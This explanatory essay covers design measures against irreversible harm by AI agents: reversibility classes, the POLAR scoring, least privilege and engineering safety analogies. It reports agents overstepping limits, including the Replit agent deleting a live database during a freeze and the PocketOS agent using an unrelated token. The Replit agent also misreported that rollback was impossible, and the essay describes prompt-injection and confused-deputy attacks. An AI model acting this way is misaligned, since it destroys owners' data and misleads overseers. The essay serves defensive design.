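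In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of manual resets by 78% without increasing the time it took to solve the task. On one simulated robot task, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training, and on another it needed about a tenth as many. Some manual resets were still necessary because a reset policy that is still learning fails to detect some dangerous states. Those failures are tolerable for a simulated robot, which somebody can put back after it falls off a cliff, but not for an agent that handles the only copy of a clinic's records.

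### Labels for tool calls: Reversibility Classes

For agents built on language models, people can instead write down in advance what each tool does and how to undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a shared vocabulary for this, called Reversibility Classes. It has five levels, shown here with examples from the booking service.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy | Example |
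|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone | List the storage volumes |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state can be restored exactly | Act, then notify someone | Edit a private settings file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Start an extra server, which staff can shut down and pay for |
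| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort; changes to access also belong here | Ask every time | Change who can log in to the cloud account |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses something, destroys it for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone | Email a guest; delete the live volume and its only backups |

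Exact restoration has three requirements:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The person or agent responsible already has the authority to write it back, without anyone else's help.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The PocketOS deletion fails the second and third requirements, even though the data was recovered. The requirements set no limit on how long a restore may take, so a company would have to add its own.

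A tool whose effects fall into several classes is assigned the highest one. Rules can lower the class for a narrowly defined use, such as a database query that only reads. Waghmare and Sufi warn against writing such rules carelessly, because a query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, can still call a function that changes data. The system assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognise, unless the tool has a trusted description from its maker. This default will sometimes block a harmless action, but the opposite default would let an agent use a tool that nobody has examined.

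The classes don't measure severity, so even an ordinary booking confirmation is R4, because the guest will read it. Waghmare and Sufi intend the classes to be used with a judgement of severity, and a person can still authorise an R4 action. Without that judgement, the booking company would have to either approve every confirmation by hand or ignore the class.

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to models through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. They put 333 of the tools in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, and 115 of the other 203 in R4.

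Tool makers can attach their own annotations under the protocol, such as that a tool only reads or that it may destroy data. Waghmare and Sufi translated these annotations into classes for the 481 tools where they could compare them with their own labels, and found differences for 118. In 61 of those cases, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask first. The annotations were stricter in 41 of these and more lenient in 20, including ten tools that the makers mark as read-only and the researchers label irreversible. The comparison doesn't show whose labels are right, because the researchers' labels are drafts.

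Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools and were higher for 67. The disagreement was greatest for R1, the class in which an agent may change something first and tell someone later. He confirmed one of its 31 tools and moved the other 30 to a higher class. This was not an independent check, because Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. The reasons for the disagreements included whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery. Both depend on the deployment, so no shared list of tools can settle them. The booking company could use such a list as a first draft, but would have to check at least the R1 entries against its own system.

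To test the classes as a gate, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In some runs, someone had attacked the agent by hiding instructions in material it read. The researchers could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. Once an agent has read data, their "session guard" reclassifies as R4 any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. The guard would have paused all 29 actions to ask a person, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes.

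All 11 extra cases depend on the modelling assumption that fetching a web page can leak data. When the researchers treated fetching as ordinary reading, the guard also caught 18. The assumption is sensible, because an agent can put a guest's name in the web address it requests, and the owner of that website will see it. Still, the result mostly shows the value of counting web requests as a way for data to leak, and is little evidence about the five classes. A pause also doesn't prevent an attack if the person then clicks "approve".

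The guard would also have triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 per run, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. Classifying actions by reversibility therefore did not reduce the number of requests, and frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve without reading.

### A score instead of a label: POLAR

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the planning definition more literally. Before a tool call that would change something, its software looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the change and scores that sequence between 0 and 1. The software relies on handwritten entries for each tool, which use five relations.

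| Relation | Meaning | Score for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly undoes this one | w |
| Bounded reversibility | The tool can undo its own effect while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another tool partly undoes the effect, at a stated loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible consumption | The tool uses up something that can't be replaced | 0 |
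| External side effect | The tool sends something outside, such as an email | 0 |

The weight w, at most 1, is the writer's confidence in the entry. A sequence's score is the minimum over its steps. In the version Kang and colleagues tested, the software refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

Suppose an airline's agent wants to change the baggage on a reservation and move the passenger to another flight. The same tool can change the baggage back, and the entry for that reversal has a weight of 0.99, so the step scores 0.99. Someone can undo the flight change by rebooking the old flight and paying the difference in fare. If that entry has a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the step scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855. The lowest step score is 0.855, so the plan passes. If the agent also wants to email the passenger a compensation certificate, that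 step scores 0. The lowest score is then 0, so the software refuses the plan and gives the email as the reason.

Taking the minimum makes sense for irreversible steps, because an average could look acceptable even if one step in ten were disastrous. But the minimum misses losses that add up. Ten rebookings that each lose a tenth of the fare score the same as one. POLAR calculates a total loss, but uses it only to choose between sequences that have already passed.

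The score also combines the writer's confidence that an undo will work with the share of the value it would recover. An exact inverse that the writer is only 81% confident in scores 0.81, and so does a recovery that is certain to work but loses 19% of the value. A company would probably want to test the first, since it might fail completely, and plan for the known loss from the second, but the score doesn't show which one it has.

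Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task reward, which measures how well the agent completed its tasks, improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on the airline tasks. On the shop tasks, the reward for the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The actions POLAR blocked most often in the shop were returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately request.

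Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reward does not measure prevented harm. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the experiment can't show how many accidents POLAR would have stopped. Another of their tests casts doubt on what caused the airline gains. They ran one of the weaker models with a version of POLAR that recognised only exact inverses. The airline's tools have none, so this version refused almost every change. It still raised reward by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests. The weaker models may have done better because POLAR stopped them from making changes, whether or not those changes were reversible. POLAR's clearest advantage is that it gives a reason for each refusal, which a person can check and correct.

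### One number for a whole set of tools

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply reversibility to the choice of tools. They sort actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that someone can compensate for, and those that are irreversible. A task's reversibility ratio, ρ, is the share of its tools in the first two groups:

ρ = (tools that change nothing + tools with an exact inverse) / all tools

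Suppose the booking agent has ten tools. Six only read, one edits code in the repository, one starts servers, one sends email and one deletes volumes. The ratio is 7/10. If the company replaces the deletion tool with one that moves a volume to a recycle bin, from which the agent can restore it, the ratio rises to 8/10.

Zhai and colleagues argue that no algorithm can avoid the losses caused by actions that have no exact inverse. If an agent has sent an email and the user then changes the instructions, a cleverer agent can't unsend it. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it means that a company that wants its agent's mistakes to be reversible has to change the agent's tools. A better model won't make a given action easier to undo, and could at most choose it less often.

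The ratio is a poor measure of danger. If the company adds ten more read-only tools, the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.85, but the deletion tool is as dangerous as before. Zhai and colleagues also claim that an agent taking n actions should expect at least (1 − ρ) × n of them to carry unavoidable costs. That would be true if the agent used all its tools equally often, but most agents read far more than they delete. Listing the tools that lower the ratio is more useful than calculating it.

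### Where the definitions run into trouble

Suppose the booking agent posts a message and deletes it a minute later, after a stranger has read it. Waghmare and Sufi class the posting as R4 from the start, and POLAR scores it 0. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction.

Which view is right depends on the message. A correction can fix a wrong check-in time if it arrives before the guest does, but it can't undo the disclosure of another guest's telephone number. A label attached to the tool "send email" has to cover both kinds of message, so R4 is the safer choice. Waghmare and Sufi leave a related problem open. They classify a change that triggers an automatic notification by how recoverable the change is, even though someone may already have read the notification.

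Restoring an earlier version of a file can erase other people's later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, another writer then changed a different paragraph, and the software restored the version saved before the agent's edit. This erased the other writer's work in all four variants of the test. A merge that removed only the agent's edit worked in all four. When both edits were on the same line, the merging software left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

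In its simple form, the planning definition assumes that only the planner changes the world, so it doesn't account for the other writer. As in the sushi example, the starting state is the wrong baseline. A restore should produce the file as it would be if the agent had never touched it, including the colleague's paragraph. This requires checking both that the agent's mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there.

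A step that is harmless on its own can also complete a harmful sequence. In the booking service example, suppose L and C are both true and the agent can also make and delete outside copies. Each deletion is labelled reversible, because the agent can make a new copy from the live bookings or restore the live bookings from the copy. But if the agent deletes the copy to save money and then deletes the live bookings an hour later, it can't recover either. Both labels were correct when they were written, but deleting the copy made the label for deleting the live bookings false.

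Software can catch this by checking the state again before each call. Under Reversibility Classes, a company can treat a destructive action as R1 if the system saves the earlier state first. If the save fails, the action returns to its original class. In this example, the second deletion would have to wait until a new copy existed. This solves the problem for destruction but not for disclosure, where an agent might read the guest list in one step and send part of it to a website in another. The session guard is meant to catch such pairs, but longer chains of permitted actions are harder to recognise.

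### The Replit deletion

Agents can also be wrong about what has already happened. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it. Although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

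The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, Replit's function for returning to an earlier version, was impossible. Lemkin wrote in a 19 July post, quoted in an AI Incident Database report, that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked. According to Replit's own description of the function, quoted by The Stack, a rollback includes database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim had he known what he had since learned. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve rollbacks and add a planning-only mode for the agent.

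If an agent wrongly says that nothing can be undone, the owner may spend days rebuilding data that still exists, or overwrite the version that could have been restored. The opposite mistake, treating a permanent action as reversible, is usually worse because it comes before the damage and can lead to it. By its own account, the PocketOS agent made this mistake about the volume it deleted. An agent's statement about whether an action can be undone is therefore weak evidence unless the agent has checked.

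Documentation is better evidence, but it can be incomplete. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way to undo a commit, which is a saved change in the version-control program Git. It worked for ordinary commits, but after a merge commit, which combines two lines of work, it didn't restore Git's record that the merge was in progress. They also closed and reopened browser tabs containing unsaved text. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, so whether closing a tab can be undone depends partly on the browser.

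The best evidence that an action can be undone is a restore someone has carried out under realistic conditions. For the booking company, this means giving an employee only the credentials staff would have in an emergency and asking them to load last night's outside copy onto a spare volume. The employee should time the restore and check that it includes yesterday's last booking.

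## Making a harm impossible and making it unlikely

A company has to prevent harm that it can't undo. It can build the system so that the agent is unable to cause the harm, or it can make the agent less likely to cause it. These two kinds of measure fail for different reasons and need different evidence, though people often call both "guardrails".

### The distinction and a test for it

A structural barrier blocks a harm whatever the agent decides, as long as its stated assumptions hold. A probabilistic safeguard lowers the chance of the harm but leaves it possible, because it works only when the agent, a classifier or a person gets a decision right.

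To tell whether a measure makes a harm impossible or only unlikely, an analyst can ask what would have to go wrong for the harm to happen anyway. Suppose the booking company has told its agent never to delete the live volume. The agent could still delete it if it failed to recognise the volume or didn't follow the instruction. Both depend on the agent, so the instruction is a probabilistic safeguard. Suppose instead that the company has given the agent a credential that can't delete volumes. The agent could then delete the volume only if the cloud provider's servers failed to enforce that limit or the agent had another credential. Someone can check for both problems before the agent starts work.

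A measure is a structural barrier against a harm, under assumptions A₁ to Aₖ, if no sequence of commands the agent could send leads to the harm while all the assumptions are true.

The table applies the test to six measures. The harm is deleting the live volume for the first five, and sending the guest list to an outsider for the last. An action classifier is a separate model that examines each command and blocks those that look dangerous.

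| Measure | What must be false for the harm to happen | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | The agent recognises the live volume and obeys | Probabilistic |
| Safety training | The model has learned to avoid destructive commands in situations like this one | Probabilistic |
| An action classifier | The classifier recognises this command as dangerous | Probabilistic |
| Human approval | The person understands the request and refuses it | Probabilistic |
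| A credential without delete rights | The servers enforce the limit, nobody has widened the credential, and the agent can't get another one; any one of these being false is enough | Structural |
| A missing network connection | The agent's machine has no route to the outside, direct or indirect | Structural |

Human approval is only partly structural. The provider's servers can hold a deletion until a manager confirms it, and the agent can't skip that step. But the deletion still goes ahead if the manager approves a request she has misunderstood, so the safeguard depends on her judgement.

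The result of the test also depends on how the analyst words the harm. A credential without delete rights is a structural barrier against deleting a volume. But if it lets the agent write to the database, the agent can still replace every booking with a blank line, and the company loses its bookings even though every assumption in the table is true. The analyst should therefore apply the test to the loss itself, "the company loses its bookings for good", and add any other assumptions needed to rule it out.

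### Inherently safer design

Chemical engineers worked out a similar distinction in the 1970s. An explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough, England, in 1974, and the engineer Trevor Kletz summed up one lesson from it in the title of a 1978 paper, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". A plant that stores a large amount of flammable liquid relies on valves, alarms and trained staff to contain it, and any of these can fail. Running the plant without storing the liquid, where possible, removes that risk.

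Kletz's approach became known as inherently safer design, which means avoiding a hazard instead of controlling it. Engineers usually list four methods, and the booking company could apply each of them to its guests' data:

- **Minimise** the amount of dangerous material. The company erases each guest's record a month after the stay, so a leak exposes weeks of guests instead of years.
- **Substitute** something less dangerous. The agent tests its code on made-up guests.
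- **Moderate** the material by keeping it in a less harmful form. The agent works with booking numbers and dates, while a separate system holds the names and telephone numbers.
- **Simplify** the system by removing what the work doesn't require. An agent that only repairs software has no need of the company's email account.

Minimising makes a leak smaller, but rules it out only for the records the company has erased. The company can't erase everything, because it needs its current guests' details to run the service. The four methods are easiest to apply at the design stage. Once the agent's daily work relies on the email account, taking the account away means redesigning the work.

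Workplace safety specialists use a related ranking, the hierarchy of hazard controls. From most to least reliable, its levels are eliminating the hazard, substituting something safer, engineering controls such as a guard on a machine, administrative controls such as rules and training, and protective equipment. The lower levels are less reliable because they depend on people doing the right thing every time.

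Human approval and instructions to an agent are clearly administrative controls. A classifier is harder to categorise because it runs automatically, like an engineering control, but has to interpret each command. A saw guard keeps a hand out without having to recognise anything, and an automatic permission check only compares each command with a fixed list. For agents, it is therefore more useful to ask whether a measure has to interpret an action than whether the measure is automated.

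### Practical elimination in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have had to decide what counts as ruling out an accident that would be unacceptable even once. They call this practical elimination. The most detailed guidance is *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, a 2024 safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency. It covers sequences of events that could release radioactive material in large amounts, or too early to protect people nearby, and whose consequences no reasonably practicable measure could limit.

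A designer can show practical elimination in two ways. The first is to show that the sequence is physically impossible, meaning the laws of nature rule it out given how the reactor works. This argument can't rely on active components, such as a valve that has to open, or on anything an operator does. The IAEA prefers this route but acknowledges it is available only in very specific cases.

The other way is to show, with high confidence, that the sequence is extremely unlikely. The designer needs enough safety measures, with margins for error and adequate independence from one another. A calculated probability can support the case but isn't enough by itself, and a designer who meets a numerical target must still consider further reasonable measures. If the argument relies on an operator, the designer must assess whether the operator will have the necessary information, be able to work in the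 conditions of the accident, and have time to spare. For example, a manager who sees only a volume's identifier and size lacks the information needed to approve an agent's deletions.

Nuclear reactor designers use both approaches against the same accident. If a reactor core melts while the cooling system is under high pressure, molten material can spray into the containment building and overheat it. In a pressurised heavy water reactor, the fuel sits in pressure tubes. These fail quickly at high temperature and release the pressure before much of the core has melted, so the IAEA considers the spray physically impossible. A reactor with a single large pressure vessel doesn't release its pressure this way. Its designers have to add a system to lower the pressure and show that the system and its operators are reliable enough to make the spray extremely unlikely.

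By this standard, few of the barriers around an AI agent make a harm physically impossible. A permission check is running software, and it can fail as a valve can. Erasing every copy of the company's data, or never laying a cable, comes closer to making a harm impossible. Most structural barriers only make a harm unlikely, and they need the kind of case that nuclear designers make for such a claim, with tests, margins and independent backups.

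Making such a case is difficult. IAEA dates the term "practical elimination" to the early 1990s and made it a design requirement in 2012. Some years later, but before the 2024 guide, Modro, Bajs and Lyubarski's *Defence in Depth and Practical Elimination of Early and Large Releases* still found no specific guidance or criteria for demonstrating it. The paper concluded that a plant that had achieved practical elimination would still need its last level of defence, the emergency response outside the plant, because the demonstrations were not good enough to justify giving it up. IAEA also still requires emergency planning. For the same reason, the booking company should keep an outside copy of its bookings even after it takes away the agent's right to delete them.

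### The Therac-25

Engineers have also replaced physical barriers with software. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. On the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20, according to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, software mainly made the machines more convenient to operate. On the Therac-25, software controlled everything, and the manufacturer, AECL, removed many of the hardware interlocks, which are devices that stop a machine from running in a dangerous state, for example by cutting the power when a part is in the wrong position. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

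According to a blog post, *The Therac-25 is a computerized device that delivers radiation treatment* (2012), the older Therac-20's software had the same flaws, but its mechanical interlocks prevented overdoses. If that is right, the Therac-20's years of safe treatment were evidence that the interlocks worked but provided little evidence about the software. Similarly, if an agent has worked for a year without causing a loss but could not have deleted anything important in that time, its record is weak evidence of what it would do with a more powerful credential.

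After the accidents, AECL added a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. The circuit doesn't need to identify the error, because it responds only to the radiation. It is an active component and can fail, so an overdose remained possible, but a software error could no longer cause one unless the circuit also failed.

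This protection depends on keeping the circuit independent of the software. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. An error in that software could disable the backup, and if the same software also runs the machine, a single fault may again be enough to cause an accident.

### How small chances add up

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p each time it is needed, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is:

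1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A safeguard that fails once in 10,000 uses (p = 0.0001) sounds reliable, but its failures accumulate:

| Number of uses | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

An agent can reach the third row fairly quickly. About 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. At that rate, if the booking agent makes 1,000 calls a day, it takes eight irreversible actions a day and reaches 10,000 in about three and a half years. Ten companies running the same agent would together reach 10,000 in about four months. Most of these actions would be harmless, such as sending an ordinary confirmation email, so n should count only the occasions when the safeguard has something to stop. That number is smaller and much harder to estimate.

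Repeated attempts do not weaken a structural barrier. If the provider's servers enforce the credential's limits correctly, they refuse the ten-thousandth request to delete a volume just as they refused the first. If someone has set the permissions wrongly, the first request succeeds. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the permissions are wrong, the chance of a loss is at most 1 in 1,000 however often the agent tries, as long as the permissions do not change.

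### What testing can show

A company might hope to show by testing that p is tiny. Suppose it runs n trials without a failure. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run of that length would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the company can say with 95% confidence that the safeguard fails less than 1% of the time. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, the company needs about three million clean trials.

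Some systems must be so reliable that testing them for long enough to confirm it is impractical. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight controller with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for over a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one. They add that a system with few inputs, which testers can run much faster than in real use, could in theory need only weeks of testing.

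Some agents are closer to that slow system than to a flight controller. A developer can run copies of an agent in parallel, so three million trials may be expensive but possible. Making the trials resemble real use is harder. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) stresses that test results predict later failures only if the test cases are statistically representative, and that nobody knows how to carry a reliability figure from one environment to another. If one hidden instruction in a million gets past the classifier, an attacker who finds it can use it every time, so the average failure rate over the trials doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed.

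Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault they found. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults tend to show up first, leaving rare ones that take longer to find and whose repair improves reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so developers need another long run without failures before they can trust it. Updating an AI model raises the same problem because tests of the old version may not apply to the new one.

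Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much confidence a clean record should give someone with no prior opinion. Under their assumptions, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. After six clean months, there is an even chance of a failure within the next six. More confidence requires other evidence, such as a simple design or a long record with very similar systems.

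These limits still hold for conventional software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the drafters of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, acknowledged in 2010 that statistical tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. One solution that Littlewood and Strigini discuss is to design the surroundings so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which a designer could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that required more safety had to get it from separate mechanisms. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler similarly advise designers not to let a system's reliability depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. The probability that an agent will choose a destructive action is one such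 quantity.

### When safeguards fail together

Another way to get a low estimated failure rate is to combine several safeguards and multiply their failure rates. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of harmful commands, and a manager who reviews what it lets through would also miss 1%. If the two fail independently, 1% of 1% of harmful commands, or one in 10,000, will get past both.

Now suppose that one harmful command in 200 looks exactly like routine maintenance, such as "remove unused volume", and that both the classifier and the manager always let it through. Each also misses about 0.5% of the other harmful commands, so each still misses 1% overall. But together they now miss at least one in 200, fifty times the earlier figure. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this increase, because their individual error rates are unchanged.

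This is common-cause failure. The booking company's single credential, which could delete both the bookings and their backups, was an earlier example. Common-cause failure limits how low the combined failure rate can go. Even if the manager caught all the other harmful commands, the two safeguards would still miss one in 200. A third reviewer who sees the same description would probably not help either. To reduce the rate further, the company needs a reviewer with different information, such as one who looks up what the volume contains.

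Butler and Finelli show how much an estimate of failure can depend on the assumption of independence. They consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that run once a second and vote on each answer. Each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two versions fail on the same run during an hour is about one in 90 million. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. Testing can't easily narrow that range. In another of their examples, joint failures are a thousand times as common as they would be if failures were independent, yet a hundred years of testing would most likely reveal none.

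Experiments have found such joint failures. Butler and Finelli report that Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Part of the reason is that different programmers make similar mistakes. Another part, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail, even if the teams never spoke to each other. Still, in *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that using separate versions brings some gain in reliability over a single version.

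The argument from difficulty should apply to AI safeguards too. An ambiguous command that misleads the agent is more likely than average to mislead a classifier, and a classifier built on the same model may also share the agent's blind spots. Building the classifier on another company's model probably helps, but multiplying the two error rates would almost certainly overstate the benefit.

Structural barriers can also fail from the same cause. If one administrator's account controls both the agent's permissions and the network rules, anyone who steals that password can remove both barriers. The IAEA lists undetected errors in design, operation and maintenance among the typical causes of such failures. Designers can reduce these failures with physical separation, different kinds of equipment and separate supporting systems. The IAEA acknowledges that full independence may be difficult to achieve.

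### The objection that nothing is impossible

Someone could object that the difference between impossible and unlikely is one of degree, because structural barriers can fail too. Hardware fails, cloud providers' software has bugs, and an employee can sell a password. Calling a harm "impossible" may also encourage the company to stop watching for it.

The objection is right about the word. No barrier in the booking company's cloud account makes a deletion impossible in the strict sense, and nuclear engineers don't claim that for most of the accidents they have practically eliminated. The distinction survives because the remaining risk comes from a different place. If a structural barrier holds whenever its assumptions are true, the harm can happen only when at least one of them is false. So:

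P(harm) ≤ P(A₁ is false) + P(A₂ is false) + … + P(Aₖ is false)

If each of three assumptions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false at some point in a year, the chance of the harm in that year is at most 3 in 10,000. This bound holds even if the assumptions don't fail independently, and it treats every false assumption as if it led to the harm. Littlewood and Strigini recommend the same caution, saying that engineers who evaluate a system that rests on an assumption can at least assume that the system fails whenever the assumption is false.

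The company may not know these probabilities, such as the chance that an employee will sell a password, much better than it knows the probability that its agent will misbehave. But it can inspect the assumptions by having an employee read the permission settings, search the agent's machine for other credentials, and try to delete a test volume with the agent's credential. Nobody can inspect a model in the same way to see what it will do with an unusual error report next month. The assumptions also don't depend on the model's intentions, so the sum of these probabilities stays the same if the company replaces the model or an attacker misleads it.

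### When the agent can change the assumptions

The reply fails if the agent can make one of the assumptions false. Suppose the agent's credential lets it edit permissions but not delete volumes. The agent can then give itself the right to delete them, so the barrier holds only if the agent chooses not to do that. The barrier is now a probabilistic safeguard, even though the settings looked correct when inspected.

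An agent can cause harm indirectly. At PocketOS, the agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task, so the limits on the credential it was supposed to use didn't restrict it. An agent can also write a maintenance script that an employee later runs with her own, wider permissions, or tell an administrator that it needs more access to finish an urgent job. In both of these cases, a person makes the final change, prompted by the agent's output.

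The analyst has to check whether the agent, using everything it can reach, could make any of the assumptions behind a safety measure false. If it could, the company can protect that assumption with another barrier, for example by storing the permission settings in an account the agent has no credentials for. If that isn't practical, the company should treat the measure as making the harm unlikely, not impossible, and plan for it to fail.

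A more capable agent also makes existing errors more dangerous. An employee might go years without noticing a wrong permission setting, while an agent trying to get past an error may test hundreds of routes in an hour. The sum above already allows for this because it assumes the worst about every false assumption, unlike an estimate based on how rarely people have exploited such errors in the past.

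The sum also leaves out any unwritten assumption, such as the one about overwriting bookings with blank lines. Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents involve errors in the requirements, including omissions and mishandled conditions, and that the Therac-25 was fairly unusual in having coding errors.

Assumptions can also become false later, as when staff forget to withdraw an exception or a provider changes what an old permission allows. An inspection in January is therefore weak evidence of what the settings are in June. The booking company can have a separate program use the agent's credential every night to try to delete an empty test volume, and alert the staff if the deletion succeeds.

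## Taking away an agent's authority to cause the harm

An agent can't delete the live bookings if no tool or credential it has, or could obtain, permits the deletion. An agent's authority is everything it can bring about with its tools and credentials, including through a chain of steps that nobody intended. It needs some authority to do its job, but companies often grant much broader rights than the job requires.

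### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the rights its task requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed it among their design principles for secure computer systems in 1975. On most computers, though, a program that an employee starts can use every right she has, so a game she has downloaded can read the payroll folder if she can. Security researchers call this ambient authority. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) note in *Authority Is Not a String* that coding agents often have it too, because an agent's tools can act on a file as soon as the agent names it.

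Ambient authority can turn a program into a confused deputy, Norm Hardy's 1988 term for a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Suppose a stranger types a message into the booking website asking for a copy of the guest list, and the message ends up in an error report that the agent reads. The stranger has no right to read the list, but the agent does, and the database server checks only the agent's credential. If the agent does what the message asks, the stranger gets the list. Every computer involved has checked permissions correctly, but none has checked who the request came from originally.

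A capability is an unforgeable reference that carries one specific right. For example, the link in a guest's confirmation email can contain a long random code that lets whoever opens it cancel that one booking and do nothing else. An agent that receives the link can't cancel the next booking by adding 1 to the booking number, because it would have to guess another code. A stranger who wants the agent to cancel somebody else's booking has to supply that guest's link, which he doesn't have. The links restrict the agent only if it has no other way to cancel bookings, such as the database password.

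### Redesigning the booking agent

The booking company can work out which rights its agent needs to fix faults, install updates and look into error reports, then remove the rest.

The company first separates test from live by opening a second cloud account and moving the test database there. The agent gets full rights in the test account, including the right to delete, and is free to break things there. The website and the live database stay in the old account, and the company removes that account's passwords from the agent's machine. It also gives the agent its own login on that machine, because under an employee's login the agent could use any credentials she has saved.

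The agent can still affect live bookings through the website's code, which it writes and which runs with the website's rights. A faulty update could garble bookings even though the agent has no credential for the live account. The company can narrow the website's rights so that its database login can add and change bookings but can't delete records or tables. It can also have an employee review each update before a separate program installs it. Review is a probabilistic safeguard, so the agent keeps some authority over live data through its code.

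To investigate error reports, the agent needs information from the live account. The company creates a credential that can read error logs and list servers and volumes, but can't delete or overwrite anything, change permissions or create further credentials. An employee then uses the credential to try each forbidden action on an empty volume, because a credential may permit more than its label suggests, as the PocketOS token did. Error logs often contain whatever a visitor typed, so the website has to remove names and telephone numbers before it writes the logs.

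Some repairs do require a change to live data. Suppose a fault in the booking page occasionally books the same room twice for the same guest, and the agent has to cancel the duplicate. With raw database access, it would write a command in SQL, the standard database language, and leaving one condition out of that command could cancel every booking. The company replaces this access with a narrow tool called "cancel duplicate booking", which works as follows:

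1. The agent supplies a booking number and nothing else.
2. The tool's program, which runs in the live account, looks up the booking and refuses unless another active booking exists for the same guest, room and dates.
3. The program marks the booking as cancelled but keeps the record, so that staff can reinstate it.
4. It sends a standard notice to the address stored with the booking.

The database password stays with the tool's program. Whatever the agent sends, it can't use the tool to delete a record or to leave a guest without a room. Once one of the two bookings is gone, the other has no duplicate and the program refuses to cancel it. (The program must handle one request at a time, or two simultaneous requests could each find the other booking still active.)

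A similar tool can replace the email account. The agent supplies a booking number, and the tool sends the standard confirmation to the guest's stored address. The agent can't choose the recipient or the wording, so it can't use this tool to send the guest list to an outsider. This protection could fail if another tool let the agent edit the stored addresses.

| Connection | Access after the redesign | Harm the agent can still cause |
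|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Propose changes, which an employee reviews | A fault that the reviewer overlooks |
| Test database | Full access, in a separate account | Loss of made-up guests |
| Live database | "Cancel duplicate booking" and "correct arrival time" | Wrong arrival times |
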